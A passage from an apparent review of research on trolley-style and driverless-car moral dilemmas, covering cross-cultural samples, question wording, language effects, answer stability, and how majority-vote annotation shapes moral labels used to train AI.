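The gap between Switch and Loop varied widely among countries with few participants but was similar in countries with many, which suggests that much of the variation was random. Among the countries with the largest samples, the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more than the gap between Switch and Loop, so cultures probably do differ in how they judge pushing someone.

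Countries also differed in how readily people approved of any sacrifice. Visitors from Eastern countries generally approved less often than those from Western ones. The usual comparisons, such as the United States with China, exaggerate this difference because Americans were among the most willing to approve in the West, while Chinese and Japanese visitors were among the least willing in the East.

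Awad and colleagues link levels of approval for such sacrifices to relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Earlier research, all of it in Western countries, had found that people who approve of these sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others. The team reasoned that seeming untrustworthy would matter more where friends are hard to replace, so people there would be more reluctant to approve. They also considered the opposite prediction, that people who must compete for new friends would take more care to seem trustworthy.

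The results fit the first idea. Across the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with approval at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge, and these links held after the team controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. But Asian countries accounted for most of the pattern, and the published statistics imply that there were only six. Among them, the correlation for Loop was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.98. The study did not test whether worries about reputation caused people's answers.

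The sample had the same skew as the rest of the website. Of the roughly 20,000 people who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. They also leaned left and were not very religious. The skew probably matters most for the levels of approval. Half of the visitors would push the large person, and Awad and colleagues note that approval in such cases has risen over recent decades to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. An older sample might well give a much lower figure.

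The shared ranking of the three cases is more trustworthy than the overall approval levels, because the same people answered all three questions, in random order. A representative sample would reverse a country's ranking only if the people who stayed away ranked the cases differently from those who took part. The same ranking also appeared in 42 countries, despite large differences in overall approval.

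Awad and colleagues call the pattern universal and think that basic features of human thinking explain it better than cultural norms do. Their evidence for a common pattern is strong for internet users but may not extend to everyone else. Their own introduction notes that most people judge accidental harm less harshly than deliberate harm, but that people in some small-scale societies don't make this distinction. Loop and Footbridge also depend on what the man in blue intends, so people in those societies might judge these cases differently, and a website that needs 200 visitors from a country is unlikely to reach those people.

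## Cross-cultural studies beyond the website

The Moral Machine's 42-country study could include only people who found the website. Other researchers have put similar dilemmas to participants they recruited themselves, through universities around the world and in villages where few people would see an online survey. Their results bear on three easily confused claims about culture. The first is that average approval differs, with more people in one country than in another willing to sacrifice one person to save five. The second is that the same features of a dilemma, such as having to push someone, change judgments in the same direction everywhere. The third is that people from different countries disagree with each other more than people from the same country do.

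Each claim could be true without the others. For example, approval could be 10 points lower in Japan than in Canada even if pushing reduced approval by 30 points in both countries and most disagreement was between people in the same country.

### One experiment in 45 countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated two American experiments that Joshua Greene and colleagues had published in 2009. They worked with 140 laboratories in 45 countries through the Psychological Science Accelerator, a laboratory network. Each laboratory recruited people from its university's participant pool or from an online platform such as MTurk. In total, 27,502 people finished the survey.

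These participants did not have to find a viral game to take part, but they were still unusual. Their average age was 26, and two-thirds were in the Moral Machine's Western cluster. About 65% were women, whereas most of the website's visitors were men. If both projects find the same pattern, an excess of one sex is unlikely to be the cause. However, the pattern may not hold for older people, whom both projects largely missed.

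Each participant judged one version of the trolley problem, rating the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable), and then judged a matching story about a speedboat and people drowning in the sea. The first experiment tested the effect of personal force, which means using one's own muscles to kill the victim. In one version, someone flips a switch that drops a man through a trapdoor in a footbridge, and in the other, someone pushes him off with a pole. The versions differ mainly in personal force, because in both the man's body stops the trolley and nobody touches him directly.

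Personal force lowered the average trolley rating by 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. Bago and colleagues counted an effect as real only if its Bayes factor was above 10, meaning that the data were more than ten times as probable if the effect existed as if it did not. Personal force and intention both met this threshold in every cluster, in both the trolley and the speedboat stories. They tested intention by comparing deaths that were a side effect with deaths that were the means of saving the others. Intention lowered trolley ratings by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

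The second experiment asked whether intending a death matters more when the killer also uses force. It needed four versions:

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Death is a side effect | Diverting the trolley onto a side track | Knocking someone off a bridge while running to reach a switch |
| Death is the means | Diverting the trolley onto a loop, where a person's body stops it | Pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley |

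In the Western cluster, intention lowered trolley ratings by 1.23 points more when the killer used force, and the evidence was overwhelming. The Southern estimate was 1.00, but its Bayes factor of 9.4 fell just short of the threshold of ten. The Eastern Bayes factor of 0.6 was inconclusive, since accepting that there was no effect required a value below 0.1. Bago and colleagues had planned for at least 1,800 people in each cluster after exclusions, but had only 690 in the Southern cluster and 323 in the Eastern. The paper describes the Southern result as inconclusive in its abstract but as a successful replication in its conclusion. The abstract is closer to the preregistered analysis.

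This is the best evidence that the same factors affect judgments across regions, at least among young, educated people. Bago and colleagues call the effect of personal force universal, but add that they mean only the cultures they tested. They also ran these tests on clusters of countries, so they could have missed an exception in a single country. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on dilemmas, therefore overstates their result when it says they found that people in all 45 countries prefer pulling the lever to pushing the man.

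The cause of the shared pattern is less clear. Bago and colleagues think universal cognitive or emotional processes may explain it, much as Awad and colleagues did for the ranking of dilemmas in 42 countries. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that Awad's team gave no evidence for this explanation. A shared norm could produce the same result if every large society teaches children not to push people.

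The team also expected people in collectivist countries to approve less of sacrifice, but found no evidence that they did. In the Moral Machine data, individualism was linked to a stronger preference for saving the larger group, so this link may not extend to other dilemmas or samples.

### Who remained after the exclusions

Bago and colleagues excluded about four-fifths of the people who finished the survey from their main analysis. By far the most common reason was that people already knew this kind of dilemma. They also excluded anyone who found the material confusing, failed an attention check, had technical problems or answered in a language other than their own.

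| Cluster | Finished the survey | Found it confusing | Already knew such dilemmas | Left in the main trolley analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 3,877 | 19% | 43% | 704 |
| Southern | 5,333 | 12% | 47% | 1,312 |
| Western | 18,292 | 9% | 56% | 3,537 |

The exclusion rules removed different kinds of people in different places. Confusion was twice as common in the Eastern cluster as in the Western, perhaps because Americans had written the speedboat stories for other Americans. The familiarity rule affected the Western cluster most. Bago and colleagues suspect that it removed educated people who had learned about the trolley problem at college, while the attention checks removed people who read less well. Apparent cultural differences among the remaining participants could therefore come partly from the filtering.

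When Bago and colleagues included the participants they had excluded, the effects of force and intention remained in all three clusters. The joint effect of the two also became clear for the Eastern trolley stories, but not the speedboat ones. The joint effect was as large or larger when the analysis included people who already knew the dilemmas. This is surprising because Chandler and colleagues had found smaller effects when people repeated an experiment. Bago and colleagues warn that such strict exclusions may be unnecessary and could hide real effects.

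### Intentions in ten societies

Interviewers can include people who cannot read by telling them a story aloud and asking a moral question about it. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) did this in eight small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers for *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*. The societies included the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. For comparison, the team also interviewed people in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a Ukrainian village. They interviewed 322 people in total, about 32 per society.

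Participants heard about someone who hit another person, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others the person acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what others would think of the person.

Across the ten societies, the odds of a judgment one point harsher on a five-point scale were about five times as high when the act was deliberate or motivated. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not statistically significant overall among the Himba or on Yasawa. In some societies, intent made little or no difference even for theft and for poisoning the well, the act people generally judged worst. These figures for single stories are rough, because only about 16 people per society heard the deliberate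 or motivated version of each story.

People in virtually every society were much more lenient towards someone who hit another person in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes were strong excuses in Los Angeles but made no difference on Yasawa. Barrett and colleagues conclude that reasons for acting matter in some way everywhere, but not to the same degree or for the same acts.

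Yasawans have a norm against speculating about other people's reasons, but that doesn't mean they cannot think about intentions. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes a later experiment that prompted people to focus on either a character's thoughts or their actions. Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harm more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did, but the prompt about thoughts influenced them more.

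Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, give a similar warning from Madagascar. People there seem to ignore whether relatives who committed incest knew they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet the same people understand intention well when they discuss other wrongs, and even with incest they can separate blame from the threat to society. A survey that asked only about incest would have led researchers to conclude wrongly that they disregard intention.

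### Opposite answers in Papua and Nicaragua

The most striking differences in average approval come from two farming peoples. In *Trolley dilemma in Papua* (2020), Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues asked the Yali, who live in a remote valley in Indonesian Papua, about a falling tree instead of a tram. The Yali were less willing than Canadians to sacrifice one person to save five. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (Winking and Koster, 2021) describes the Yali rate as lower than any reported before.

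Winking and Koster found the reverse in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua. A local assistant read each dilemma aloud and showed a picture of it. The dilemmas involved a trolley or a cattle stampede, in which a man could save five people by closing a gate or by pushing someone into a gap in the fence. In the first study, of 95 adults, about 94% said they would pull the trolley lever and 78% said they would push the man off the bridge. For the stampede, 94% would close the gate and 62% would push. Of the Moral Machine's 42 countries, only Vietnam had an approval rate for pushing above 62%.

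In a second study, 120 adults rated eight such actions, and at least 60% called each one good or very good. Ratings were slightly lower when the action involved pushing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The adults also judged calling a man into danger no more harshly than letting him walk into it without a warning. People in industrialised countries usually judge a harmful act more harshly than a harmful omission. Earlier researchers had also found no difference in a Maya community in Mexico, although people there rated both as bad. Some of the factors that affect the judgments of internet users in 45 countries may therefore matter less in villages.

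Most participants explained their answers without being asked. One pointed out how much work it would be to bury five people. Another said that the Mayangna were few, so five deaths would be a heavy loss, and others mentioned the children who would lose their fathers.

The first study reached about three-quarters of the village's adults, and the second reached everyone available. Both had better coverage than any national sample described so far, but they covered only a single village. The answers were also unstable. Among 47 people who took part in both rounds of the first study, refusals rose from 8.5% to 27.7%, which made Winking and Koster doubt the measure. Most people still approved in the second round.

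### When the same dilemma means different things

The Yali told the researchers that they feared revenge from the dead person's relatives, who might attack whoever had acted, his family or even the whole village. Michał Białek, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person* (2021) that refusing to sacrifice someone could therefore be "a cold calculation" of costs and benefits.

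Suppose a man wants as few people as possible to die, and acting would kill one person instead of five. If he expects revenge for that death to kill five more people, he should refuse, because six people would die if he acted and five if he didn't. A Canadian who expects no revenge could say yes on the same principle. A researcher would therefore be wrong to score the man's refusal as respect for the victim's rights.

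This is a failure of measurement equivalence, which requires that a question measure the same thing in the groups being compared. Winking and Koster argue that researchers can't interpret such results if they can't tell which option respondents think saves more lives.

Courts could have the same effect as angry relatives. Suppose one country jails the owner of any driverless car that leaves its lane and kills someone, while another pays the victim's family from a public fund. Car owners in the first country might vote for staying in lane only to avoid prison. The survey would show a moral difference between the countries even if people in both thought the car should save as many lives as possible.

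Careful translation does not solve this problem, which can remain even when every word is correct. Researchers could ask participants what they think will happen to the person who acts, or tell half of them that nobody will punish him and see whether the gap between countries narrows. Participants' comments can help too. Revenge killings also occur in the Nicaraguan village that Winking and Koster studied, and one elderly participant mentioned them but added that the man had still saved five people. The comments gave Winking and Koster good reason to think that villagers approved because of the lives saved.

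Comparing effects instead of levels only partly solves the problem. If fear of revenge lowers approval equally for pulling a lever and for pushing a man, it cancels out of the difference between them. But the victim's relatives may place more blame on someone who pushed him than on someone who pulled a lever, in which case fear of revenge accounts for part of the apparent effect of pushing.

### The language of the question

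Language can also produce a difference that looks cultural. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave 725 people the footbridge dilemma in either their native language or a foreign one. The participants were native English speakers who had learned Spanish and native Spanish speakers who had learned English. The table shows how many would push the man.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Spanish |
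|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 18% | 40% |
| Native Spanish speakers | 47% | 19% |

The two groups gave almost the same answer when each used its own language. If everyone had answered in English, Spanish speakers would have seemed 29 points more willing to push, and a researcher might have attributed the gap to their more collectivist culture. If everyone had answered in Spanish, English speakers would have seemed 21 points more willing.

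People did not simply answer at random in the foreign language, because that would have moved approval of pulling the lever towards 50%. Approval was 81% in the native language and 80% in the foreign one. Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, also found weaker emotions, but these did not explain the change in people's judgments. Geipel and colleagues suggest that social and moral norms come to mind less easily in a foreign language.

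Later work confirms the moral foreign language effect but suggests it is smaller. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples totaling 9,672 people. It found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations in dilemmas about harming someone directly and no reliable effect in less personal ones. An effect of that size would raise approval from 18% to about 28%, rather than to the 44% that Costa and colleagues found on average.

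Researchers disagree about whether fluency weakens the foreign language effect. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found that more fluent speakers were less likely to choose the sacrifice, but *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) found that fluency made no difference. Researchers therefore can't correct a country's result from its English proficiency alone.

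The lack of a Vietnamese version of the Moral Machine may therefore help explain Vietnam's high approval for pushing, though one country is weak evidence. Bago and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding the 7% of people whose native language was not the language of the survey, but this meant that migrants and members of linguistic minorities were more likely to be left out.

The differences in average approval are therefore strong evidence that people give different answers, but much weaker evidence that their values differ by the same amount. The samples, the language and the expected consequences can all add to the gap or hide part of it.

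### Differences between and within countries

A real difference between two national averages can be small compared with the disagreement within each country. For example, American and Japanese visitors to the Moral Machine differed by about 8 percentage points in how often they saved the larger group. If the two countries had supplied equal numbers of choices, country would explain less than 1% of the variation among those choices, although some of the remaining variation comes from differences between scenes rather than between people.

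Barrett and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because their statistical model separates differences between societies in how harshly people judged from differences between individuals within a society. In the stories about intent, the variance was 1.05 between societies and 0.81 between individuals. In the stories about excuses for hitting someone, the variance was 0.37 between societies and 1.60 between individuals, or about four times as large.

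Societies also differed in which acts or excuses they took most seriously. Including those differences raises the figures for societies to 1.69 and 1.09, so societies still differed more than individuals in the first set of stories and less in the second. The comparison favours finding larger differences between societies than between individuals, because the model treats an individual's special dislike of thieves, for example, as random error, and because Barrett and colleagues chose ten very different societies, from foragers to residents of Los Angeles. The claim that differences between countries exceed those within them has the least support of the three, and these results suggest that whether it holds depends on what people are asked to judge.

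Students in one country resemble each other in age and education, so surveying them probably understates how much the whole population disagrees and makes differences between countries look relatively larger. Anthropologists reach some of the people whom student surveys miss, but mostly in small villages. Neither kind of study is likely to include factory workers in Izmir, bus drivers in Lagos or pensioners.

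## Experiments on how the question is asked

Suppose researchers survey 100 people who match the public perfectly and all answer carefully and honestly. Eighty want driverless cars to ignore age, and the other 20 want cars to spare the young. The survey shows a crash that will kill either a child or an old person and offers only those two outcomes. Of the 80, who have to pick one, 60 save the child and 20 save the old person. The other 20 all save the child. The result is 80 to 20 for the young, an apparent preference of 0.60 on the AMCE scale, although four-fifths of the sample wanted cars to ignore age.

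Nothing is wrong with the sample, so researchers can find out how many people resemble the 80 only by changing the question.

### Letting people choose equality

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran three studies on how the question is asked. For the first, they recruited about 3,000 people through Prolific in quota samples meant to match the United States and Britain on age, sex and ethnicity. They relaxed the age quota after a few days and ended up with 328 Americans over 58 instead of the planned 467.

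Participants answered eight questions about general policies rather than particular crashes, one for each of the Moral Machine's attributes except species. One question asked whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. Some participants, selected at random, saw only two options like these. The rest could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

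Of those forced to choose, 87.7% saved women rather than men. Of those who could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about numbers, where people most often chose to save the larger group.

Participants were randomly assigned to see the third option, so this is strong evidence that a forced choice can hide a wish for equality. The forced answers also favoured the same groups as the website's results, so the simpler questions alone do not explain the disagreement. However, the preferences differed in size. The 87.7% to 12.3% split in favour of sparing females would be 0.75 on the AMCE scale, well above the website's 0.49 for age, even though sparing females was one of the website's weaker preferences. When a question mentions only sex,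 someone with a slight preference for sparing women gives the same answer as someone with a strong one.

Bigman and Gray removed 647 people, more than a fifth of the sample, for failing at least one of three attention checks. One check asked whether the survey had offered an option to treat people equally. People who had chosen that option would probably find it easier to remember, so the check may have removed too many people who had not chosen it. But the exclusions cannot explain the main result. If half of the participants saw each version, support for equal treatment would still be about 80% for sex and 65% for age, even if nobody removed from the three-option version wanted it.

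The second study, run on MTurk, tested whether people had liked the third option only because it did not mention killing. In the new wording, the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this option for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Some people may see crossing on red as a pedestrian's own decision, unlike being old or male.

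In the third study, 993 MTurk workers chose which of two driverless cars should be allowed on the road. The first considered only features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The second also considered personal features such as age, sex and status. Almost 90% chose the first car. This is weaker evidence about age than it seems, because it was another forced choice. Someone who wanted cars to save children but was appalled at favouring the rich had to reject the second car to avoid the part they disliked.

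Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the website that made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might reveal a racial bias, but they would not show that people want to share the road with cars that treat pedestrians differently by race.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that visitors to the Moral Machine could not say explicitly that age should be ignored. But every scene varied at least two features, so visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have based their choices on another feature. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared.

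This argument assumes that people who want a rule that ignores age will also ignore age when they have to choose a victim. Sixty of the 80 people in the invented survey did not, and were not necessarily inconsistent. A person can think that a manufacturer should not rank lives by age and still save the child when the only alternative on the screen is to kill her. The website's result for age could also have arisen even if about half of its visitors ignored age.

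The reply's second objection is to the wording. The two unequal options in the first study said who would be killed, while the equal option sounded entirely pleasant. Awad and colleagues suggest that it would be just as accurate to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They point out that on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in the second study, which used the less pleasant wording. (The version printed in *Nature* misstates this as a fall of 16 points "to 27%".) The wording probably explains part of the fall, but the second study also used different people, and large majorities still favoured ignoring sex, fitness and status.

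The team also had unpublished answers to a question that let visitors say they had no preference. At the end of a session, visitors who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions saw a slider for each of the nine attributes. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and visitors could place it in the middle to value both equally. The team analysed the answers of 585,531 people who had moved at least one slider.

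Equality was the most common slider setting for sex, fitness, staying on course and pedestrians against passengers, where preferences in the dilemmas had been weak, but not for species, number, age and lawfulness, where they had been strong. Only social status produced a clear conflict, because visitors had tended to spare high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equality. Awad and colleagues think the dilemmas may have exposed a bias that visitors would not want a car to act on.

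The sliders are a less independent check than they appear, because the software started each one at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made. A visitor who had mostly saved the young found the age slider already set toward the young, and had to drag it back to the middle to express a belief in equality. The team also looked separately at people who had moved each slider, but someone can move a slider and still stop short of the middle. Only about a third of visitors moved the least-used slider. The result for status is more convincing than the others, because visitors who chose equality usually had to move the slider from its starting position.

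| Preference | Most common slider answer | Most common answer in Bigman and Gray's surveys when equality was allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | Save more people | Save more people |
| Females, the fit, people of high status | Equal | Equal |
| The young | Save the young | Equal |
| People crossing legally | Save them | Equal in the first survey, save them in the second |

The two teams' results are more alike than their exchange suggests. Given the chance, people most often reject distinctions by sex, fitness and status, and most often want to save more lives. The results differ mainly on age, which was one of the website's three strongest preferences. The slider answers came from volunteers who had just finished a game of forced choices. That makes them weaker evidence of what the public wants than the quota samples, though those samples still leaned towards younger people.

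### Equality by lottery

An engineer cannot tell from "treat equally" whether the car should keep to its lane, as Ruth wants, or draw lots. In one of the online surveys in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021), 389 Americans decided whether an empty driverless car should kill one pedestrian, kill two others, or choose between these outcomes at random with equal odds. All three options mentioned killing, so the objection about pleasant wording does not apply.

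About 68% chose to kill the one pedestrian and 31% chose the lottery. The lottery would kill 1.5 people on average, so nearly a third accepted a higher expected death toll to avoid having the car select the smaller group. This agrees with the evidence from the equality surveys that most people want the number of deaths to matter, but also shows that a large minority do not.

Another 372 Americans considered an algorithm that had to send the only available specialist to one of two Covid-19 patients. One was 50 with a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85% chance. The lottery was chosen by 51%, while 32% saved the older patient and 17% saved the younger. More people preferred a random choice when it was unclear which option would do more good.

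People might choose a lottery simply to avoid a hard decision. To test this, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 72 German students to divide 100 points among three people according to how moral they thought each had been. The first had taken money from one person, the second had taken money from two, and the third had let a computer choose between those outcomes. Half of the students gave the most points to the person who had let the computer choose, and 46% to the person who had taken money from only one. Many people therefore seem to regard a lottery as morally right, at least when only money is at stake.

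### Passenger or pedestrian

People's answers also depend on whom they imagine themselves to be. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked people to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. In their first study, a car had to kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian. A majority spared the pedestrian from either viewpoint, but people who imagined being the passenger sacrificed the pedestrian 32% of the time, compared with 23% for those who imagined being the pedestrian.

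In the last of their seven studies, the majority's choice of whom to sacrifice depended on the viewpoint. The researchers had 128 people in a Danish laboratory judge 28 varied dilemmas from each of the three viewpoints. With up to a minute per decision, participants sacrificed the pedestrians 58% of the time when they took the passenger's viewpoint, but 43% of the time when they took the pedestrian's.

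Observers in the online studies answered much like passengers. Frank and colleagues suggest this was because most participants often used cars, and warn that surveys of representative American samples will probably over-represent the passenger's view. A quota for women over 70 would not correct this, because many of them drive, while Ruth does not and is at risk from driverless cars only as a pedestrian.

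The time allowed for a decision also affected people's choices. In the first study, people given five seconds sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5% of cases, compared with 36.5% for those given 30 seconds. Among people who imagined being the pedestrian, the figures were 4% and 60% when the car carried two passengers. Frank and colleagues conclude that people who answer quickly follow a simple rule against harming pedestrians, while those who answer more slowly give more weight to the number of lives at stake.

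The size of that gap is doubtful. The third study averaged fewer than 50 people per group. The researchers also discarded people in the five-second group who took more than about seven seconds and people in the 30-second group who took less. This removed slow deciders from one group and fast deciders from the other, so the groups no longer differed only in how much time they had. The Danish experiment avoided this problem by repeating any dilemma that a participant failed to answer in time. It still found a difference, but a smaller one. As observers, people under time pressure sacrificed pedestrians 39% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had longer.

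### Text, pictures and virtual reality

Small details in a picture can also change the result. In another study by Frank and colleagues, some people saw the passenger in the front of a self-driving car and others saw the passenger in the back. Neither picture showed a steering wheel. People who imagined being the passenger sacrificed the pedestrian 18% of the time when the passenger sat in front and 45% of the time when the passenger sat in the back. The researchers think participants treated the person in the usual driver's seat as partly responsible.

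Redrawing the traffic lights in a picture reversed one finding. In the sixth study, people were less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on red than one who used a crosswalk normally. The team suspected that participants thought the red light was for the car. For the Danish experiment, they drew separate lights for the car and the pedestrian, and participants were much more willing to sacrifice the jaywalker.

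The Moral Machine showed crashes from above and gave visitors plenty of time to look at them, whereas a driver would see the road through a windscreen. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared the two kinds of experience in experiments with 85 and 93 people, mostly students at a German university. Participants saw two obstacles ahead, shown either as realistic figures or as text, and decided which to spare. In the first experiment, some participants wore virtual-reality headsets and had about four seconds to decide, while others used an ordinary screen without a time limit.

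Across the versions, participants saved children about 90% of the time, elderly people about 10% and females about 60%. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that the methods measure much the same thing. The overall pattern supports this, but the samples were too small to determine whether virtual reality changed the preference for the young. In the second experiment, participants valued the elderly more when they saw figures instead of the word "elderly". The word may have made age more prominent, or participants may have had trouble seeing that the figures were old.

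Giving people only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to answer weakened their preference for the young. This could mean snap judgments are more egalitarian, but people may just have pressed the wrong button or misjudged someone's age.

All the versions forced participants to choose. The similar results therefore suggest that an inexpensive online survey can replace a driving simulator for studying whom people would save, but they do not show whether people want a car to consider age.

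The form of presentation mattered more in *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), which used everyday driving by humans instead of fatal crashes. In one story, a parent driving a child to school comes to a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, stops or speeds up, and either arrives safely or has a minor collision. The researchers asked 457 professional ethicists to rate from 1 to 10 how acceptable the driver's behaviour was. About half read the stories and the others watched computer-generated videos.

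| Change in the story | Effect on ratings in text | Effect on ratings in video |
|---|---|---|
| Good driver instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying a traffic rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

Ethicists who watched the videos approved more of drivers who obeyed traffic rules, while those who read the stories approved more of drivers who broke them. Averaging the two groups' responses would have made it seem that traffic rules hardly mattered to either group.

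Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation for the reversal in the text version. An earlier study with the same kind of stories and a similar sample did not find it, so it may not be reliable. The researchers also excluded more than 40% of participants, mostly for incomplete or overly uniform answers. The videos opened with striking scenes of cruelty or kindness, which may have distracted viewers from the minor collisions that followed. Even so, if people rate the same events differently in text and on video, a survey in only one format cannot establish the public's general view of bad driving.

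### Asking the same person again

People also give different answers when the question stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this with choices about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Like the Moral Machine, these dilemmas compare people who differ in several ways. The researchers gave 30 people in one study and 82 in another up to ten sessions over two weeks. The sessions repeated six pairs of patients, shuffling the order of the patients and their details to make the repetition harder to notice.

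In the second study, participants almost never changed their answers in easy cases, where one patient had nearly every advantage. In three cases that divided opinion, they departed from their more frequent answer 12% to 14% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin all 20 times a case came up would do so about 41% of the time. Misclicks explain few of the changes, because participants had to confirm each choice and reversed fewer than 2% of them. Participants changed their answers more often in cases they found difficult.

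Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier work on dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which 8% to 20% of people switched between approving and disapproving of a sacrifice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. These rates may be underestimates, because two-thirds of the people who passed the attention checks did not complete enough sessions to be included, and those who did may have been more careful.

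Unstable answers distort a group average less than they distort a description of one person. Suppose that 60% of people usually prefer the first patient, and that everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. A single survey would show 57% support for that patient, only 3 points off, but about one person in seven would have given an answer they usually reject. A system that learns one person's values from a single session would treat such an answer as a real preference. Keswani and colleagues trained simple models to predict participants' choices and found that the models made more errors for people whose answers were less stable.

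Some changes may be improvements, since a person who has thought about kidney patients for two weeks may have a better-considered view than on the first day. The later answer would then deserve more weight. But Keswani and colleagues found that some participants considered fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, and others seemed to vary at random. Researchers cannot tell from the choices alone whether someone has changed their mind, settled on a clearer principle or stopped paying attention.

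People may also have no settled opinion for a survey to find. In their reply about the Moral Machine, Awad and colleagues concede that different survey methods may draw out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences". The kidney results make this more plausible for hard cases but less plausible for easy ones, where people gave almost the same answer every time.

### When the choice is real

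The deaths in all of these experiments were hypothetical, and participants knew it. Awad and colleagues defended hypothetical questions in 2020, arguing that researchers could not yet record consumers' actual choices. Driverless cars now operate in some American cities, but riding in one does not reveal which crash rule the passenger prefers.

Researchers can make the consequences real if they replace death with something milder. Bodenschatz and colleagues had German students earn money by doing a tedious task. Some of them then decided whether one person or two others should lose their earnings, or let a computer choose at random. The 52 students in the hypothetical version knew that everyone would be paid whatever they decided. The 50 deciders in the real version knew that their choice would cost somebody an average of €8.70, about an hour's pay for a student assistant.

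| | Hypothetical | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Take from one person | 56% | 48% |
| Choose at random | 35% | 46% |
| Take from two people | 10% | 6% |

Bodenschatz and colleagues suggest that people favour randomising more when the dilemma is real. Their data are compatible with that but do not establish it, because the difference of 11 percentage points has a margin of error of about 19 points. Real consequences could have had no effect or even made randomising slightly less popular. The researchers would have needed roughly 300 deciders in each version to detect a true difference of that size reliably.

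## Who supplies the moral judgments used to train AI

Survey answers about crashes and kidney allocation usually appear in journal articles, where readers can question the sample. Developers can also train AI systems directly on moral judgments. Many of the annotators who write or label these judgments come from the same pool of paid online workers as survey respondents, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice can't see whose labels shaped the answer.

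### One label's route into a model

Suppose Ruth's daughter wants to move her into a care home, but Ruth wants to stay in her flat. A company that is building a system to judge everyday situations describes the case in a sentence and shows it to five annotators. Each clicks "acceptable" or "wrong". The form doesn't ask for reasons, but they have some:

| Annotator | Label | Unrecorded reason |
|---|---|---|
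| 1 | Acceptable | Ruth's safety comes first |
| 2 | Acceptable | The daughter can't cope alone |
| 3 | Acceptable | Ruth will get used to it |
| 4 | Wrong | Ruth can decide for herself |
| 5 | Wrong | Children should look after their parents at home |

The company's software stores the case under the majority label, "acceptable", and discards the other labels. Engineers then train a model on many such records, adjusting it until it gives the stored labels a high probability. This record affects the model as it would if all five annotators had agreed. If a user later asks about a father who wants to stay on his farm, the model will probably call moving him acceptable, because the case resembles Ruth's.

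Majority voting makes minority views rarer in a dataset's labels than they are among its annotators. Suppose one annotator in five thinks relatives should never overrule an old person, and a company picks five annotators at random for each case that raises the question. That view becomes the label only when at least three of the five hold it, which happens about 6% of the time. Asking 25 people per case would make each label more stable, but the view would then almost never become the label.

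The company could instead keep all five labels and train the model to predict a 60:40 split. But Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) note in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that researchers commonly reduce such differences to a majority vote and document too little about the annotators and their disagreements.

### Datasets of moral judgments

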